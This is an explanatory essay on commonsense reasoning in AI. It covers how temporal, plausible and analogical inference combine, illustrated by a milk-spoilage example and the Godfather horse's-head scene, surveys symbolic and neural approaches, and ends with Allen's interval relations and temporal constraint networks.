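# Commonsense reasoning as a combination of temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning

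## What commonsense reasoning is, and the three kinds of inference in it

Commonsense reasoning is the use of everyday knowledge to reach sensible conclusions about ordinary situations. Someone who sees a friend carry a newspaper into the kitchen concludes, without noticing any effort, that the newspaper is now in the kitchen. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give computers this ability since the late 1950s.

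Many everyday questions require several kinds of inference at once: working out when things happened, concluding what is likely but not certain, and inferring from what happened in a similar case. The best-known argument for building machines that combine them comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose paper *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists integrating different kinds of reasoning among the field's unsolved problems.

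### Knowledge and the use of it

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, events and people that nearly every adult knows and rarely states, such as that the dead stay dead and that you have to be near something to pick it up. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who first proposed a program with common sense, gave a rough list of what this knowledge covers in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990): the effects of events and actions, the properties of material objects, how people come to know things, and what they believe and want.

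Understanding even very simple texts takes a surprising amount of commonsense knowledge. In *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of a textbook, Davis takes a few lines from Beatrix Potter in which Peter Rabbit eats nothing, says that he would like to go home and then drops half the onions. A five-year-old follows this easily, but the three clauses involve quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication. Davis also warns that the theories in the book come almost entirely from people with a twentieth-century Western education, and that some of them would have seemed unnatural in other times and places. "Nearly every adult" therefore means nearly every adult in some community.

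Commonsense reasoning is the process of applying these facts. Erik Mueller distinguishes the facts from the reasoning in the preface to his textbook *Commonsense Reasoning*, the source of the newspaper example. To place the newspaper in the kitchen, a reasoner needs to know that walking takes a person from one location to another, that nobody is in two places at once, and that an object moves along with the person holding it. It also needs a way to apply these facts to this friend and this newspaper. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque (2022) emphasize this second requirement in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, where they define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge in pursuit of ordinary, practical goals. Knowing whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear may help someone win a trivia game, but by this definition that knowledge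 alone is not common sense.

Programmers can draw the boundary between knowledge and reasoning in different places. They can write the rule "held objects move with their holder" as a sentence in a knowledge base, a store of facts that the rest of the program consults, or build it into the procedure that updates objects' positions. The sentence is easier to change and can be used for more purposes, but the built-in rule usually runs faster.

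### The milk on the counter

At about 8:00 someone takes a carton of milk out of the refrigerator. At 18:00 a cook finds it on the counter and must decide whether to use it. The cook remembers leaving cream out for an afternoon last summer and finding it curdled. Most people would form an opinion about the milk before smelling it to check, and this section is about how they reach that opinion.

Some commonsense reasoning is **deduction**, inference whose conclusion must be true if the information it starts from is true. If the milk was put on the counter at 8:00 and has stayed there since, then by 18:00 it has been there for ten hours. A later discovery can overturn that conclusion only by showing that one of the starting facts was false. Davis points out in the textbook chapter that this is convenient for a program's designer, because if everything in the knowledge base is true and the program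 only deduces, everything it concludes is also true. Davis adds that much commonsense reasoning is unavoidably not deductive.

**Temporal reasoning** is inference about order, duration, and what changes or stays the same over time. In the encyclopedia article *Commonsense Reasoning* (1990), Davis calls it "probably the most central issue in commonsense reasoning" because almost every application involves change. Davis describes change using *fluents*, conditions that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the light is on" or, in the cook's case, "the milk is on the counter".

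The cook has to solve two temporal problems, how long the milk stood and whether it stayed out the whole time. The first is a subtraction, and the answer is approximate because 8:00 is approximate. The second is uncertain because nobody watched the carton all day. Someone may have put it back after breakfast and taken it out again at 17:45, in which case the milk is probably fine. The cook assumes that this did not happen, relying on *persistence*, the assumption that a fluent keeps its value until something changes it.

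**Plausible inference** means drawing a conclusion that is reasonable given what is known but not guaranteed to be true. The milk has probably spoiled, because milk left in a warm kitchen all day usually spoils. That rule is a *default*, an assumption held unless there is evidence against it. If the cook finds that the carton is unopened long-life milk, which is heated and sealed so that it keeps without refrigeration, the cook takes the conclusion back.

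Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* if a new fact can make the reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion. Deduction is monotonic, because a valid proof stays valid when a premise is added. In McCarthy's example from the 1990 paper, a customer orders a bird cage, and the builder assumes it should have a top. The builder then learns that the bird is a penguin and drops that assumption.

Plausible inference also includes *abduction*, inference to a likely explanation. In an example from Davis's textbook chapter, a person finds the mailbox empty and infers that their spouse has come home. This inference can fail because other explanations are possible. Plausibility also comes in degrees. A dropped glass will probably break, but *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a paper on how people and language models judge such cases, notes that this is much less likely if the glass is very sturdy or does not fall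 far.

**Analogical reasoning** is inference about one case from the structure it shares with a better-known case. The cook knows that the cream, a dairy product, went bad after hours outside the refrigerator. The milk is also a dairy product that has been out for hours, so the cook expects the same result. The inference depends on the relation between warmth, time and spoilage, not on the fact that both products are white.

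Temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning are each a *kind of reasoning*, meaning a type of inference with its own inputs, rules and typical errors. In temporal reasoning, the cook may subtract correctly but miss an event in between. In plausible reasoning, the cook may apply a sound default to the one carton that is an exception. In analogical reasoning, the cook may be misled by the memory of the cream if that afternoon was far hotter than today.

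The three kinds overlap. Persistence concerns time, but it is also a default, because the cook drops it on hearing that someone put the milk away at noon. Davis and Marcus list reasoning from similar cases as a form of plausible reasoning, so the inference from the cream also counts as plausible reasoning. Analogical reasoning still deserves a separate name because it works from a single remembered case, while a default works from a general rule.

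*Integration* is the use of several kinds of reasoning on one problem so that each can use and correct the others' results. The cook does this without thinking. The ten hours on the counter matter only because of the default about warm milk, and the comparison with the cream depends on how long each was left out. If the milk is in a sealed carton marked "long-life", the default no longer applies and the comparison no longer holds.

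### From the advice taker to scripts

McCarthy presented the first plan for a machine with common sense at a symposium of Britain's National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. The paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, is usually dated 1959, when the proceedings appeared. It proposed a program called the *advice taker*, which had not yet been built. Earlier programs had manipulated logical formulas, but the rules of thumb that guided their search were part of the program itself. McCarthy wanted to express these rules in the same formal language as the facts, so that a user could improve the program's behaviour by telling it things. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduced "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it was told and what it already knew.

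The worked example is a trip to the airport. The premises are that the speaker is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, and one can walk around the home and drive around the county. Given the speaker's wish to be at the airport, the program would deduce that the speaker can walk to the car, that driving from there leads to the airport, and that doing the two in sequence achieves what the speaker wants. The last line of the deduction is a command to walk to the car, and deriving it triggers the action.

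There are sixteen premises. McCarthy required each one, apart from the goal and the starting position, to be something that any machine able to find its way about would already have in memory. This was because a programmer who added facts tailored to this one trip would have anticipated the problem for the machine. McCarthy could only sketch how the program would pick these sixteen premises out of everything else in its memory.

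In a 1989 draft called *What is Common Sense?*, McCarthy recalled that colleagues thought well of the lecture but for a long time did not take up its plan, because nobody managed to write down commonsense facts in a form that was logical, plausible and reasonably general. The work became easier in the late 1970s, when McCarthy and others found ways to formalise nonmonotonic reasoning, and by 1989 "some tens of people" were working on the problem.

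Their usual method, as Davis describes it, begins with a *microworld*, a small and idealised domain. The researcher collects inferences in it that everyone finds obvious, works out what knowledge would justify them, and designs a formal language to express that knowledge. One of Davis's microworlds contains only people, their sex, and who is whose parent or spouse. This is enough to solve the old riddle in which a man without brothers or sisters says that another man's father is "my father's son". From definitions of brother, sister, father and son, Davis proves in four steps that the other man is the speaker's son. Researchers wrote similar theories of time, everyday physics, plans and other people's minds. In 1984, Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down commonsense knowledge by hand on a far larger scale.

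A rival tradition had formed by then. One of its founders was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom McCarthy had named in 1958 as a partner in designing the advice taker. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) complained that most theories built thought out of pieces "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain how quickly and well common sense works. He proposed a larger unit, the *frame*, which is a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the particulars, normally already filled with defaults that better information can replace. A party frame might assume a cake until someone mentions ice cream. When a frame fits the situation badly, its links to other frames supply another to try. Minsky acknowledged the gaps, describing the paper as "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory".

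Roger Schank of Yale University applied the idea to stories. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, he introduced the *script*, a kind of frame that holds the normal sequence of events in a familiar situation. The restaurant script has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. It has roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and each action makes the next one possible.

In Schank's test story, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The phrase "the waitress" makes sense without an introduction because the restaurant script already includes a waitress. A program with the script can also fill in details the story omits, such as John sitting down. The yelling doesn't fit any of the script's four scenes, so the program attaches a smaller script for complaints. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson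 reported a working program of this type, SAM, in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975).

The two traditions favoured different kinds of reasoning. According to Brachman and Levesque, the logicians focused on deriving conclusions from general truths, while Minsky and Schank focused on recognising patterns and drawing analogies with remembered experience. Davis and Marcus observe that the informal researchers studied analogy much more than the mathematical ones did. Both traditions used defaults, which appeared as exceptions to logical rules in McCarthy's work and as pre-filled slots in Minsky's.

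Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, belong to neither tradition. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it produces its answers piece by piece, each new piece depending on the text so far. Its developers do not write axioms, frames or scripts into it. Any commonsense knowledge it has comes indirectly, as *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) puts it, from very large collections of text, and is stored in the network's numerical settings.

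## The argument that one kind of reasoning is not enough

Davis and Marcus published their survey of the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Few commercial systems at that time made significant use of automated commonsense reasoning, largely, in their view, because nobody had come close to building a satisfactory reasoner. They listed five obstacles. Three concern knowledge, and a later section covers them: researchers poorly understand many everyday domains, rare facts vastly outnumber common ones, and it is hard to decide how general a rule should be. A fourth is that situations that look simple can be logically complicated.

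The remaining obstacle is that commonsense reasoning almost always involves plausible inference, which takes many forms. People rely on unreliable data, on rules whose conclusions are only likely, on defaults, on similar cases and on typical cases. They also assume that their information is complete, as when someone finds no Sunday buses in a timetable and stays at home. According to Davis and Marcus, researchers did not know how to do all these forms of reasoning acceptably well in every commonsense situation, or how to integrate them.

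Temporal reasoning illustrates why integration is a separate problem. Davis and Marcus considered automated reasoning about times and durations largely solved, because it usually requires solving only a few simple inequalities. But a program must first work out those inequalities from the text, and writers leave many temporal relations for the reader to infer. In 2015, programs could not date the events in news stories with much accuracy.

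Davis and Marcus also compared five approaches to commonsense reasoning. Two are the traditions already described, the mathematical work that followed McCarthy and the informal work of Minsky and Schank. The others are large hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc, web mining (programs that extract facts from web pages) and crowdsourcing (collecting facts from many non-experts). They graded how much researchers in each approach typically emphasised eight objectives, four of which appear here. The objective "range of kinds of reasoning" refers to explanation, generalisation, abstraction, analogy and simulation.

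| Approach | Plausible inference | Range of kinds of reasoning | Close analysis of basic domains such as time | Breadth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Little |
| Informal | Moderate | Substantial | Little | Moderate |
| Large hand-built knowledge bases | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Web mining | Little | Little | Little | Substantial |
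| Crowdsourcing | Little | Little | Little | Substantial |

The grades are the two researchers' own judgements of what people were trying to do, not how well they succeeded. Even so, no approach is graded "substantial" in all of the first three columns.

Davis and Marcus doubted that any "silver bullet" would solve everything, and made two recommendations that are easy to confuse. One was to combine approaches, for instance by using a mathematical theory of some basic domain to interpret facts that a web-mining program had collected. The other was to bring analogy, conjecture and reasoning to the best explanation into mainstream work, which had concentrated on deduction, classification and statistics. These recommendations are distinct because a program could combine approaches without ever drawing an analogy.

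### The horse's head in the bed

Their most elaborate example comes from the film *The Godfather*. The singer Johnny Fontane wants a film role, so his godfather, the Mafia boss Vito Corleone, sends Tom Hagen to Los Angeles to get it for him. The studio head, Jack Woltz, refuses. Woltz then wakes up with the severed head of his prize stallion in his bed. Viewers see at once that Hagen is threatening to kill Woltz.

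The viewer's understanding of the scene is surprisingly intricate. In Davis and Marcus's analysis, Hagen foresaw while planning the operation that Woltz would work out who was behind it. He also wanted Woltz to conclude that Hagen could just as easily have him killed if he kept refusing. Davis and Marcus use the scene to illustrate hidden logical complexity and do not sort its inferences by kind, but sorting them shows what each kind contributes.

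The viewer uses temporal reasoning to put plans and events in order. Hagen asks, Woltz refuses, the horse dies, Woltz finds the head, and another killing may follow. Hagen makes his plan before the horse dies, anticipating Woltz's reaction. Without this order, the viewer could not tell whether the head was a response to the refusal or the reason for it. The viewer also relies on persistence, assuming that Hagen still wants the role for Johnny and that whoever got into the bedroom last night could get in again. Otherwise, the killing might be revenge over a closed matter, with nothing left for Woltz to do about it.

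The viewer infers the culprit and the motive by plausible reasoning. The film does not show anyone killing the horse, and an obnoxious studio head may well have other enemies. Hagen is the best guess because he has an unmet demand and works for people who kill. If a groom confessed, the viewer would drop that guess. A viewer who accepted only conclusions that were certain would know that the horse was dead and that somebody had put its head in the bed, but not who did it or why.

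The viewer still needs an analogy to see that Woltz's own life is in danger. The horse was under Woltz's protection and Hagen had it killed anyway. Woltz sleeps under the same protection, so Hagen could have him killed too. Without the analogy, the viewer would understand that Hagen had hurt Woltz to make him give way, and might expect him to have more horses killed.

Wolff's (2018) computer model of the scene, described in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence*, replaces the analogy with a hand-written rule that a Mafioso may persuade a person to act by killing something that person loves. With this rule and a few facts, the program connects the dead horse to the demand for Johnny's role, but it does not conclude that Woltz might be killed next. Wolff acknowledges that his interpretation differs from Davis and Marcus's but considers it arguably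 just as valid.

Wolff could easily have written a rule that killing a man's animal is a warning to the man, and the program could then have inferred the death threat without an analogy. So whether a problem needs an analogy depends partly on which rules the reasoner already has. A viewer who knows this convention from other gangster films can apply it, but someone who meets such a threat for the first time has to draw the analogy.

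The inferences in the scene also support one another. If the killer meant to threaten Woltz, that explains why the head was in the bed and not in the stable, and it makes Hagen a likelier culprit. Because the viewer already suspects that Hagen wants something from Woltz, the viewer naturally compares the horse with Woltz, not with Woltz's other horses.

Temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning do not cover the whole scene, however, because the viewer must also keep track of what Hagen expects Woltz to believe. Davis and Marcus note that researchers had good theories of what poker players know about one another's hands, because researchers can assume that every player thinks the situation through completely. But researchers had no workable theory of how a teacher figures out what students have misunderstood.

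### Three different claims

Examples like this one can seem to support three different claims. The first is that everyday problems call for several kinds of reasoning. The second is that a machine needs a separate component for each kind. The third and strongest is that no single mechanism could do them all.

Good evidence supports the claim that everyday problems call for several kinds of reasoning. In both the horse's head scene and the example of the milk on the counter, leaving out one kind of reasoning means missing a conclusion that people ordinarily draw. But these examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show how common such problems are. Wolff's rule also shows that a large enough stock of ready-made rules can replace some analogical reasoning.

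The case for separate components is mostly practical. A small program that solves inequalities will never get the order of events wrong if it starts from the right inequalities. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for this kind of division in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. Belle and Marcus think it plausible that language models excel at tasks that appeared in their training but struggle with slight variations, whereas logical reasoning must still work when names or symbols change. They conclude that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

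If they are right, a machine needs a solver alongside its network, but not necessarily separate components for time, defaults and analogy. One of their main examples is AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for proving geometry theorems, in which a language model generates ideas and a symbolic engine carries out the deductions. This division is unrelated to the distinction between temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning.

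An argument that no single mechanism could handle every kind of reasoning would have to cover mechanisms nobody has built yet. Davis and Marcus never offered such an argument, and their remark about silver bullets only expresses a doubt. The claim is false if taken literally, because an ordinary computer is one mechanism that can run a different program for each kind of reasoning. The interesting version of the claim is that no single *procedure* could handle them all.

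The variety of everyday problems does not imply either of the bolder claims. Addition and subtraction are different operations, and children make different mistakes in each, but computers commonly do both with the same circuit, subtracting a number by adding its negative. One procedure might likewise carry out temporal, plausible and analogical reasoning. The bolder claims are also independent of each other. An engineer could build a separate component for each kind of reasoning out of networks with the same design, and two mechanisms might be enough for three kinds.

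Because everyday problems vary, any machine with common sense, whatever its design, has to reach every kind of conclusion a problem calls for and revise each in light of the others.

### Could a single mechanism meet the requirement?

Supporters of probability theory can point to one formula that already does much of the work. Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner how to update beliefs on new evidence:

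P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *e* is the evidence and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence depends on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

Suppose a viewer hears only that Woltz's horse died in the night, and puts the chances at 90% for natural causes, 8% for some unknown enemy and 2% for Hagen. Then the horse's head turns up in Woltz's bed. The chance of that is practically zero if the horse died naturally, perhaps 1% if an unknown enemy killed it, and 20% if Hagen did. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives roughly 0 for natural causes, 0.0008 for the enemy and 0.004 for Hagen. Dividing Hagen's figure by the total puts the probability that he did it at about 83%. The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would favour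 Hagen. If a groom then confesses, repeating the calculation lowers the probability that Hagen did it, so the formula also works when a reasoner has to withdraw a conclusion. The order of events affects the starting probabilities, because Hagen becomes a more likely suspect once Woltz has refused him. A good analogy can also raise a starting probability.

Some philosophers, including Peter Lipton, hold that choosing the best explanation is simply this calculation done without numbers. Igor Douven disagrees. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025), he holds that people who reason this way give the best explanation a bonus that appears in neither factor of the formula, and that this may even be an improvement on Bayes.

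The main reply to the probabilists is that the formula supplies neither the hypotheses nor the numbers. Belle and Marcus complain that researchers who combined probability with logic largely ignored where the probabilities came from, and that the resulting systems did not scale. Someone also has to think of the hypothesis that the horse stands for its owner before anyone can judge how probable it is. A program could in principle give a starting probability to every hypothesis it can express and then search through them, but the number of candidates becomes enormous when the hypotheses are as intricate as Hagen's plan.

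Marcus and Davis had argued against treating the mind as a near-optimal engine of probabilistic inference in an earlier paper that Wolff summarises. That argument concerns human minds, so it leaves open what a machine might do. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, who specialise in knowledge representation (the branch of AI that writes knowledge down in explicit symbols), gave a more recent assessment in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023). They still found no comprehensive account of plausible reasoning and little understanding of how the various approaches relate to one another. They drew several of their points from a survey by Davis, so their assessment is not entirely independent.

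In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander argue that analogy is the core of all thinking. On this view, even applying a default involves analogy. To use the rule that milk spoils in a warm kitchen, the cook first has to recognise the stuff in the carton as milk, which means seeing that it is like things the cook has met before. The rule itself also comes from many such comparisons. Brachman and Levesque partly agree, since they consider analogy and similarity central to common sense and want researchers to study them again.

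Any two things are alike in countless ways. Davis and Marcus observe in a footnote that a reasoner which compares cases instead of applying rules still needs some way to choose which features to compare. A horse and a studio head are both mammals, both expensive and both in California, but none of this matters to Woltz. It matters that Hagen can reach both of them, and the viewer notices this likeness because they already have some idea of what Hagen wants.

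Some temporal conclusions also don't depend on analogy. Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, so Mozart died first. Anyone can check this without knowing of a similar pair of composers, and a reasoner who relied only on resemblance might get it wrong. Hofstadter and Sander could reply that people learned to handle such inequalities by analogy. Even if they did, a machine would still need to apply the inequalities exactly.

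Wolff himself proposes that a single process of information compression does all the reasoning. The SP system, the computer model in his 2018 paper, stores all its knowledge as patterns, which are rows or grids of symbols. When new information arrives, the program looks for stored patterns that overlap with it, tries many ways of lining them up, and keeps the alignment that lets it encode the new information most briefly. Its inferences are the parts of the stored patterns in that alignment that match nothing in the new information.

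In one demonstration, Wolff gives the program a few features of an unknown plant, including chlorophyll, a hairy stem, yellow petals, numerous stamens and a meadow habitat. The best alignment identifies it as a meadow buttercup and links it to stored patterns for its genus, family and higher groups, from which the program infers that the plant is poisonous and photosynthesizes. The program recognizes the plant and infers its other properties in the same operation. Wolff reports that the system can also handle defaults with exceptions, chains of reasoning and inference to causes, and he expects that keeping all knowledge in one format will make these easy to integrate. He fairly complains that researchers seem to have developed the successes Davis and Marcus list, such as the theories of time and of categories, separately and with no common framework.

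Wolff's own paper shows that the proposal is incomplete. He had not yet applied the system to temporal reasoning or to action and change, and suggested only that a program might manipulate periods of time as if they were rods of different lengths. The *Godfather* model depends on the Mafia rule, which he wrote by hand, so it shows that the system can apply such a rule but not that it can find the analogy itself. Wolff expects the system to reason from similar cases by learning an abstract pattern from a set of them. This may work when there are many cases to learn from, but the cook has only one, the cream from a single afternoon.

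Compression may also need help from other processes. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a symbolic program with no neural network that looks for short programs that reproduce the data it has seen. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, for a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. However, AlexNot finds its short programs through an evolutionary search that needs pattern-matchers to guide it, and one section of the paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need". Wolff's system also searches and matches patterns, so calling compression its single mechanism groups several processes under one name.

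### Whether a trained network can acquire it all

The approach with the most practical success is to train one large network and let it learn every kind of reasoning in the process. The best argument for this is that the people who wrote its training text used all of them. To predict how a crime story continues, a network has to capture something about the order of events, the likely culprits, and what a threat to one thing implies for another. Nobody needs to decide in advance how many kinds of reasoning there are or how to combine them.

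In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies to Marcus's argument that the silly mistakes of GPT models show that they lack the skill of modelling the world. Alexander thinks that humans have no such separate skill, but have "complicated messy thought patterns" which, when they work well, come close to what a tidy formal model would give. If he is right, a network can lack a separate component for modelling the world without lacking anything that people have.

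Floridi and colleagues argue that language models produce text from learned associations and only appear to reason towards explanations. In their invented dialogue, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model generates two explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and ranks the slip as the better one. In their view, the model is following a familiar storyline that it cannot check, and the storyline would be wrong if Bob was diabetic and had fainted.

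This objection supports separate components less than it seems to. Someone watching *The Godfather* cannot check anything either, and still understands the threat. Floridi and colleagues are mainly concerned with how a model reaches its answer, so on their account even a model that was always right would only appear to reason. Everyday problems require correct answers, and much of the evidence Floridi and colleagues give on correctness comes from tests of older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. A later section examines the recent results.

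Marcus has found support for his views in the success of the language-model industry. His 2026 article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* attributes the quality of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to the symbolic program that Anthropic built into it rather than to the size of the network. He describes that program as largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. If he is right, the network benefits from a conventional program working alongside it, although branching instructions fall far short of a component for analogy.

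ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had outperformed humans on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test that takes place in unfamiliar environments. While working, the model kept compact symbolic notes on each environment, such as the positions and lengths of its parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and labelled his comments very tentative.

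The notes suggest that explicit symbols are useful. But if the network learned to write them during training, OpenAI did not have to design a separate component to produce them, which supports those who expect one network to learn everything. Marcus points out that outsiders know little about how the system works, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

Since 2015, the argument has changed mostly in emphasis. Davis and Marcus asked for analogy and other neglected kinds of reasoning to join the mainstream, whereas Marcus's recent writing is mainly about combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Belle and Marcus consider this neuro-symbolic approach probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

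### Knowing when to use what you know

Brachman and Levesque, who define common sense by how it uses knowledge, think researchers have put too much effort into collecting facts and too little into when and how a machine should apply them. They complain that many AI programs are "fact calculators". A user types in some axioms, presses a button marked "INFER" and receives a conclusion that matters only to the user. The program has no goals or history of its own, and it does nothing with the result.

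Brachman and Levesque's clearest example is Cyc. By 2019 the project had built more than 1,100 specialised inference procedures to work on its millions of facts, but they judged that it still lacked common sense. This is evidence against the idea that a separate component for each kind of reasoning is enough to produce common sense.

In their own account, people spend most of the day on routines, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work, that take little thought. Common sense starts to matter when something unusual happens. People then quickly draw on past experience to find a plausible explanation or a sensible next step, and turn to slower, more careful analysis only if that fails. A machine would therefore need an overall control system to detect when a routine has gone wrong, select which knowledge to use, and determine when to try something else or give up.

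One of Davis and Marcus's examples fits this diagnosis well. A robot waiter picks up a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot might have a stored fact about insects and hygiene and a sound procedure for concluding that the guest would object, but it will still pour the wine if pouring is a routine and nothing prompts it to look at the glass and reason about what is in it.

Brachman and Levesque's paper calls for a research programme. It reports no experiment and relies on the record of earlier systems, so it cannot show that better control would fix them. Its diagnosis also doesn't require a particular architecture, so a single trained network that reacted to the cockroach before pouring would satisfy it.

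The example makes combining kinds of reasoning look harder, because each additional kind gives the machine more choices about what to do next. When Woltz finds the horse's head, he could work out when the horse died, wonder how the intruder got past the staff, or compare this horse with others he has lost. To understand the threat, he has to think of comparing the horse with himself.

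## Temporal reasoning: order, duration and change

Between 1983 and 1991, researchers published exact procedures for working out both how long the cook's milk stood and whether it stayed out all day. The procedures work less well when the information is in ordinary prose, and they contain no facts about how long milk keeps.

### Thirteen relations between intervals

People often know the order of events without knowing their dates. For example, "We found the letter while John was away" places one event within another. James Allen's *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983) represents this kind of knowledge using intervals, which are stretches of time with a start and an end. Allen argued that giving each event a date, or even a range of possible dates, is not enough, because this cannot express that two events happened at different times when nobody knows which came first.

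In the table, X⁻ is the start of interval X and X⁺ is its end.

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X⁺ < Y⁻ | Breakfast is over before dinner begins |
| X meets Y | X⁺ = Y⁻ | The milk's time in the refrigerator ends as its time on the counter begins |
| X overlaps Y | X⁻ < Y⁻ < X⁺ < Y⁺ | The radio goes on before the cooking starts and off halfway through |
| X starts Y | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ | Chopping is the first stage of the cooking |
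| X during Y | Y⁻ < X⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ | The phone rings and stops while the cook is cooking |
| X finishes Y | Y⁻ < X⁻ and X⁺ = Y⁺ | Seasoning is the last stage of the cooking |
| X equals Y | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ = Y⁺ | The oven light is on exactly as long as the oven |

Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two time intervals. One is "equals", and the other twelve form six pairs of converses, such as "before" and "after".

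New relations follow from known ones by *composition*. Davis and Marcus give an example that fits Allen's scheme. The Battle of Trenton took place during the Revolutionary War, which ended before the Civil War began, so Trenton came before the Civil War. The Battle of Gettysburg took place during the Civil War, so a second composition puts Trenton before Gettysburg.

Composing two temporal relations can leave several possible answers. Suppose that breakfast was before a phone call, and that the call came during a power cut. Breakfast must have ended before the power came back, but it may have started before, after or at the same moment as the cut. Five relations between breakfast and the cut are therefore possible: before, meets, overlaps, starts and during. If the toaster worked all through breakfast, then breakfast and the cut shared no time. Only "before" and "meets" remain, so breakfast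 ended before the power failed or just as it did.

Allen's program does this for a whole network of intervals. For each pair, it keeps a list of the relations that are still possible. When a user adds a fact, the program composes it with the neighbouring facts, removes the relations that no longer fit, and repeats the process for every list that got shorter. Finding exactly which relations remain possible is intractable in general, because the work can grow extremely fast with the number of intervals. Marc Vilain and Henry Kautz suggested reasoning about start and end points instead. This is fast, but it cannot express a fact such as "the call came either before breakfast or after it".

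None of the thirteen relations specifies how long an interval lasts. The milk's time on the counter can be "during" the cook's absence whether the milk was out for ten minutes or ten hours.

### Inequalities and shortest paths

*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) handles durations by writing temporal facts as limits on the difference between two times. Each limit has the form Y − X ≤ c, which means that time Y comes at most c minutes after time X. If c is negative, Y comes before X.

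Let Z be 8:00, O the moment the milk came out and F the moment the cook found it. "Out at 8:00, give or take 15 minutes" and "found at 18:00" become four inequalities, in minutes:

- O − Z ≤ 15 (out no later than 8:15)
- Z − O ≤ 15 (out no earlier than 7:45)
- F − Z ≤ 600 (found no later than 18:00)
- Z − F ≤ −600 (found no earlier than 18:00)

Adding the second and third inequalities gives F − O ≤ 615. Adding the first and fourth gives O − F ≤ −585, so F is at least 585 minutes after O. The milk was out for between 9 hours 45 minutes and 10 hours 15 minutes, if it stayed out the whole time.

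With dozens of inequalities, a program needs a systematic way to choose which to add. Dechter and colleagues draw a point for each time and, for every inequality Y − X ≤ c, an arrow of length c from X to Y. Adding the lengths along a route of arrows is the same as adding the inequalities. Every route from O to F therefore gives a valid upper limit on the milk's time outside, and the shortest route gives the tightest limit. Standard shortest-path algorithms, like those in route planners, find it quickly.

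Suppose the cook also remembers taking the milk out at least five minutes after the school bus came, and the bus never comes before 8:00. If B is the time the bus arrives, this adds the inequalities B − O ≤ −5 and Z − B ≤ 0. The old route from O to F, through Z, has length 15 + 600 = 615. The new route, through B and then Z, has length −5 + 0 + 600 = 595, so the milk was out for at most 9 hours 55 minutes.

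The same picture also shows contradictions. If a housemate says that the milk was out for eight hours at most, the program adds an arrow of length 480 from O to F. The loop from O to F to Z and back to O then has length 480 − 600 + 15 = −105, which is impossible because the milk would have to come out at least 105 minutes before it came out. A set of such inequalities has a solution exactly when no loop has a negative length, so a negative loop proves that at least one of the inequalities is false, but not which one.

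Temporal reasoning takes more computation when facts offer alternatives. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John drives to work in 30 to 40 minutes or takes a bus for at least 60, and Fred drives in 20 to 30 minutes or joins a carpool for 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. If John drove and Fred used the carpool, a shortest-path calculation gives a departure time for Fred between 7:20 and 7:30. If John took the bus, he arrived no earlier than 8:10, so Fred left no earlier than 7:50 and would have reached work by carpool no earlier than 8:30, which contradicts Fred's arrival by 8:10. A program can test each combination separately, but ten two-way choices produce 1,024 combinations.

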